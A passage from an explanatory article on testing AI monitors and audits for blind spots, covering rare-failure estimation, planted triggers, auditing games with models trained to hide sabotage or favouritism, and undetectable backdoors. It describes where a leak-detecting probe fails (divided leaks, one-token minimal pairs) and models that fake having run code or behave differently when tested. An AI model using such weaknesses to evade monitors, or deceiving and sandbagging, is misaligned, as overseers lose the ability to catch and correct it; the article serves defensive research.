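The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations, and a poor fit makes the estimate wrong. Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and tokens, and corrected a bug in the published code for activation extrapolation. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than activation extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same in the two-layer model. The results varied greatly between input distributions. Splitting's loss was about a ninth of activation extrapolation's on Python code ending in a colon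 in the one-layer model, but about four times as high on hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model. They attribute the worst underestimates on such strings mainly to the poor fit of the assumed distribution.

The ranking reversed under a heavier penalty for underestimates, because activation extrapolation tends to overestimate. The proper scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. A developer screening for catastrophes might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, while one with little time to investigate false alarms might prefer splitting.

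The measured probabilities used as true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a typical error of about 48%. The methods' errors varied much more than this across tokens, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of them.

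A logit gives a graded score for any single token, but many dangerous behaviours have no obvious equivalent. Xun and colleagues point out that an AI agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. A trigger may also be all-or-nothing. If a score rose with each correct token, a searcher could find the three-token trigger described earlier by trying the 50,000 possible tokens in one position at a time, which would take at most 150,000 attempts instead of 125 trillion. But if the score rose only when all three tokens were correct, splitting would have no partial successes to build on.

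The activations found by splitting also may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety. None of these tests on small models involved a realistic conversation or a behaviour longer than one token.

### When the trigger is missing from the test

Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one real query in 10 million and always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 real queries has only a 0.01% chance of including it. Without it, the test might find that elicitation probabilities exceed 10⁻⁹ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁸·⁸ for the top 0.1%. The Gumbel method would then forecast an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸ for the most dangerous query in 10 million, when the true value is 1. The forecast could be accurate for ordinary queries and still miss the trigger, because the trigger doesn't belong to the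 same tail.

The rule of three still holds here, because its bound doesn't exclude failures as rare as one in 10 million. But it fails if the test and deployment distributions differ. A test of a billion standard harmful questions could miss the trigger phrase entirely, while an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every query.

The other methods have the same weakness. Importance sampling can correctly estimate the risk of a harmful answer to each test query without measuring the risk when the trigger is added to that query. Activation extrapolation recombines what the model computed on inputs without the trigger, so the combinations may not include the trigger's effect. Splitting explores a distribution fitted to those same activations. An estimator can therefore miss the failures it is meant to measure. Developers could check for this by planting a trigger and seeing whether the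 estimate rises.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability. This would cover even a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. But three random tokens would match that three-token trigger with a probability of only 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, over 100,000 times smaller than the lowest probabilities in their tests. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model almost never met it by accident, or accidental cases would far outweigh the one that mattered.

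Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic. This would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment, and could warn developers about dangers that grow gradually as more people use the system. The updated forecasts would give no warning before the first use of a trigger if similar queries without the trigger all looked safe.

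## How can a particular system be tested for blind spots?

Developers can look for blind spots by planting cases whose correct answer they already know. Ordinary traffic rarely supplies such cases, because people seldom read what a monitor fails to flag. A basic procedure has three steps:

1. Write down every assumption behind the system.
2. For each assumption, build cases that violate it and no other.
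3. Measure detection and false alarms as the violation grows.

Each test case should break only one assumption. If a missed case is longer than the training texts, in a different language and about a new kind of attack, the team can't tell which difference caused the miss. The team can then increase the violation gradually to find where detection fails, and compare that point with what the system will meet in real use. A monitor that fails above 100,000 tokens may be fine for a service that limits texts to 10,000.

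Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software and wants to know if the agent ever sends customer data outside the company. Its monitor is a probe with one hidden layer, which scores each token from the agent's activations. The monitor averages the scores over every run of 20 tokens and flags a record of the agent's work if the highest average passes a threshold. The team trained it on 4,000 records of about 2,000 tokens each, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless records. (The monitor and all its results are invented.) The team writes down five assumptions:

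- Similar activations should get similar scores.
- The training set contains enough examples of every kind of leak.
- Records in real use are about as long as the training records.
- A leak occupies one continuous stretch of text.
- A second monitor would catch what the probe misses.

### Planting a wave in the labels

To measure how smooth a network's learned function is, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues planted a signal in the labels of CIFAR-10. A label normally gives all the probability to the correct class. The researchers spread some of it over the other classes, by an amount that rose and fell in a sine wave as the length of the image's list of pixel values increased. They then trained a network on the altered labels and calculated

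(loss on ordinary validation labels) − (loss on altered validation labels)

A network that learns the wave does better on the altered labels and worse on the ordinary ones, so the difference grows. All six networks tested learned slow waves before fast ones. One fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but had not learned the fastest after 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave sooner.

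The test requires training a new copy of the network from scratch, which takes too much compute for a large language model but little for a probe. The company's team could pick a direction in the activations, add a wave along that direction to the target scores, train a copy of the probe and measure what share of the wave appears in its output on new records. A linear probe would fail the test, because its score can only rise or fall steadily along any direction. The team should try several directions, since Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a network learned waves more easily along directions in which natural images vary a lot.

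Researchers tested trained networks by moving in small steps along a straight line from one image to another and recording how quickly the predictions changed. A sudden change suggests high frequencies in the function the network has learned. Using this method, they found that a network trained to imitate another network's predictions was smoother than the original. Developers who train a small monitor to imitate a large one should therefore test the small one separately, although this evidence comes only from image networks.

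### Training on fewer and fewer examples of one danger

The next test measures how many examples the monitor needs to learn a particular kind of danger. The team chooses a kind of leak it already knows, such as customer data in error reports, and trains copies of the probe with 300, 100, 30, 10, 3 and no examples of it. The team then resets each copy's threshold to give 1% false alarms and measures its recall (the share of these leaks it flags) on the same test cases. Results from three examples depend heavily on which three are chosen, so the recall for each number of examples should be averaged over several random selections.

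The number of examples and their share of the data can have different effects, so it is worth testing 30 examples among 4,000 records and 30 among 40,000 separately. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered far more than the share when language models learned triggers, but this may not hold for a small probe.

The copy with no examples is probably the most informative, because it is the closest available substitute for a danger nobody has foreseen. The team can repeat the test, leaving out each known kind of leak in turn. If recall is good only when the omitted kind closely resembles the others, the monitor probably won't recognise anything really new.

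The closest published experiment concerns triggers rather than monitors. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to respond to secret conditions, and varied the number of training examples. The models could learn a condition that depended on a single secret position in the input, but they never did better than chance when the condition was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. A curve for one kind of danger may therefore be a poor guide to another kind with a more complex rule.

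### Minimal pairs

A team can test a monitor with minimal pairs, which are two cases that differ in one small way that reverses the correct answer. For example, in one version of a program, the agent sends customer records to the company's own server, and in the other it sends them to a stranger's server whose address differs by a single token. The team counts a pair as correct only if the monitor flags the leak and passes the harmless version. A monitor that gives both versions the same answer gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs.

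A pair of nearly identical inputs, one safe and one dangerous, violates the smoothness assumption more strongly the less the two inputs differ. A team testing a monitor can start with pairs that differ by a dozen tokens and work down to pairs that differ by one. It also needs pairs where a small change, such as renaming a variable, should not affect the monitor's score, to find out whether the monitor is reacting to superficial details.

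People won't think of every useful edit, so the team should also use software to search for edits that fool this monitor. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their search, which is guided by a reward model's own scores, with random edits and edits based on a list of likely weaknesses. All three methods found bad answers that the reward model scored too high, but only their search was effective at finding good answers that the model scored too low.

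### Varying the length, position and share

A 60-token leak makes up 3% of a 2,000-token record but only 0.03% of a 200,000-token one. Adding harmless text therefore changes both the record's length and the leak's share of it. To tell their effects apart, the team needs two series of records, one in which the leak stays the same while the record grows, and one in which both grow together so that the share is constant. In further tests, the team moves the leak from the beginning to the end of a record and divides it into pieces.

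The test also needs harmless records at each length, because a pooling method that prevents dilution may raise false alarms instead. Kramár and colleagues set a good example by reporting nine separate error rates, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks, since a single average would have hidden most of what they learned. They kept four of the nine kinds of test text, including both kinds of long text, out of the training and validation data.

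### Comparing different designs

The team can check whether a second monitor would help by running it on planted leaks that the first one missed. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide, because even an accurate monitor adds little if it misses the same leaks.

Two copies of one design are likely to share errors, and even models with different designs may do so. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models make similar mistakes more often than expected from their capacity (how complex a function they can learn) and training data alone.

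Reusing one tool for many audits creates a similar problem. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Developers can save money by training one oracle and using it on many fine-tuned versions of a model. But the oracle then has the same blind spots in every audit, as MINT's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) explains in its account of work by Fornasiere and colleagues. Oracles work best on behaviour that came from an identifiable fine-tuning step, and find it harder to detect behaviour that emerged in pretraining or gradually across post-training.

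Two monitors with different designs can also help with unlabelled traffic, because people can read the records on which the monitors disagree. This won't reveal a leak that both miss.

### How many planted cases are enough?

If the monitor misses a share m of some kind of case, a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss requires this many independent cases, rounded up:

log(0.05) / log(1 − m)

If a system's miss rate is 1%, a test needs 299 cases to have at least a 95% chance of revealing a miss, since the chance of seeing none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. The test needs only 59 cases if the miss rate is 5%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

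These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Suppose a team writes 23 leaks and makes 13 versions of each by changing the names, for a total of 299 cases. If the monitor treats all versions of a leak alike, the 299 cases provide no more information than 23 would, and the chance of seeing a miss is about 21%, not 95%.

The team also needs about 300 cases for each condition, not 300 in total. With twelve conditions, a monitor could miss every case in one and catch every case in the rest, and its average detection rate would still be about 92%.

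The table shows what the company's team found. Each detection rate is based on 300 cases or pairs, except those in the last row, which are based on 60 leaks that the probe missed.

| What the team measured | Mild violation | Moderate violation | Severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the planted wave learned | 95% (1 cycle) | 40% (4 cycles) | 2% (16 cycles) |
| Minimal pairs judged correctly | 90% (12 tokens differ) | 62% (3 tokens) | 20% (1 token) |
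| Leaks of one kind caught | 95% (300 training examples) | 86% (30 examples) | 30% (no examples) |
| Leaks caught in longer records | 96% (2,000 tokens) | 95% (20,000 tokens) | 95% (200,000 tokens) |
| Harmless records flagged | 1% (2,000 tokens) | 10% (20,000 tokens) | 60% (200,000 tokens) |
| Divided leaks caught | 96% (one passage) | 70% (a few pieces) | 10% (many pieces) |
| Probe's misses caught by a second monitor | 70% (language model) | – | 15% (another probe) |

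The probe detects leaks well in long records, but it raises too many false alarms to be usable there, which a test of detection alone would not show. As with maximum pooling, a longer record has more chances to pass the threshold. If a record 100 times as long had 100 independent chances of a false alarm, each with a probability of 1%, the false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The team could set a separate threshold for long records, then measure how many leaks the probe still catches.

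The results on minimal pairs are more worrying. When one token differs, the probe judges both cases correctly in 20% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each case. This may be because the probe has trouble learning any function that changes rapidly, as the wave test showed. More training pairs might not fix this, so the team may need a larger probe or a different design.

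The language model catches 70% of the leaks that the probe missed when it is given those records. A cascade that forwards only suspicious records would not send it most of them. The company could also give it a random sample of the records that the probe classifies as safe.

After changing the monitor, the team should test it on planted cases held back from the earlier tests. Otherwise, a better score may show only that the monitor has learned the earlier cases.

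### Auditing games

This procedure can test only assumptions that somebody wrote down. An auditing game is more open-ended. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, teams of researchers looked for a hidden objective related to reward hacking. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can attempt the same game many times. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic also ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

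*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

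In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher had two hours to classify all five, using about 2,100 test conversations that an AI agent had generated and scored.

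| Game | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Teams of researchers | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Many AI agents combined | 42% of attempts |
| AuditBench | AI agent that could only chat with the model | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the best additional tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Saboteur game | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
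| Saboteur game | AI agent and a researcher | 3 of 3 saboteurs, with no false accusations |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the games differ in difficulty and in what counts as a win. Within AuditBench, success also depended greatly on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest type, so the 58.0% is a poor guide to how well the best tool would work on a model that hides its behaviour well.

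Some planted behaviours depended on context. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents that could only chat with it rarely discovered this. Another tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agents a clue. With this tool, the agents found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

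The AI agent's failure in the saboteur game is a good example of how averaging can hide a danger. The agent almost always identified the sabotage correctly when it scored and summarised individual conversations. But the benign models also misbehaved in various ways, and two of the three saboteurs had average scores no worse than the benign models did. The overall report on those two didn't mention sabotage. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which is similar to maximum pooling, where only the highest score counts. This was still a fairly easy test, because the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal the sabotage.

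Access to the training data can give auditors an unrealistic advantage. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, another newsletter, mentions the criticism that sparse autoencoders helped in the 2025 game mainly by letting auditors search incriminating training data. It also describes a newer tool that writes explanations of a model's activations. Agents with this tool found the hidden cause without the training data, although the explanations often contained invented details.

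### Testing for a behaviour without knowing its trigger

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a suspected behaviour whose trigger is unknown. The method fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere.

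Researchers planted five behaviours, such as failing to warn users of danger, that appeared only when a model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. For each model, they trained a control without the behaviour. They couldn't tell the models from their controls using ten kinds of adversarial prompt. But when they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control did. The share of parameters matters because with too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour easily.

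The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though the researchers' own test prompts didn't elicit this. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as fine-tuning all of them. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. However, an auditor still has to guess the behaviour and find a suitable control, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

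### Searching for behaviour nobody suspected

Automated search can find behaviour that no auditor thought to list. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns that such searches found in open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Anthropic has developed a search over categories of user queries instead of individual prompts, which could help show what sort of situation causes a failure. *BLOOM-WILT* reports that automated auditors with no way to steer towards rare, spontaneous behaviour are inefficient at finding it.

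A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe work at OpenAI to estimate this. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

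For kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. A standard test built from difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst estimate was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

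Simulated traffic also looks less like a test, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

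The simulation's size still limits which failures it can detect. The researchers aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of replies, which by the rule of three takes around 100,000 conversations. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million (the chance that it would is about 10%).

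Once a model is in use, users' reactions can also provide evidence of blind spots. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using a reasoning model to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from these reactions. This could reveal some failures that a monitor missed, but not harm that the user wanted or never noticed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

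Planted cases include only the behaviours that testers think of, and they may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged gradually could be spread more widely through the model. A monitor that catches every planted case has passed a useful test, but it could still miss many natural cases.

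Some deliberately planted behaviours may be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer.

The first uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. If one-way functions exist, any classifier can be altered this way, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If each message had only one valid signature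 among all 256-bit strings, a tester would be guessing among about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, so planting 299 cases, or 299 billion, would make no practical difference. Someone who inspected the network might notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't disguise it.

The second result is stronger but applies to far fewer kinds of network. For random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a simple network, the company can hide the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers that set the first layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from one without a backdoor, even given all the network's parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple ReLU network, but not for networks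 whose layers are all trained, such as large language models.

These theorems rule out any general, efficient test that would certify a stranger's model as free of backdoors. They concern deliberate tampering, so they don't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable failures. A client could reduce the risk of a backdoor by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring proof that the company followed the agreed procedure.

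Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples can't achieve the same secrecy. If the poisoned examples are enough to teach the model a trigger rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. But the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding those may be the hardest part.

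Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The client adds different random noise to several copies of the input, has the model classify each copy, and averages the answers. This removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, including one that activates a backdoor. But the guarantee of accuracy assumes that the correct answers vary smoothly. In a task full of minimal pairs, where one small change reverses the correct answer, the defence would average away the distinctions that the monitor most needs to make.
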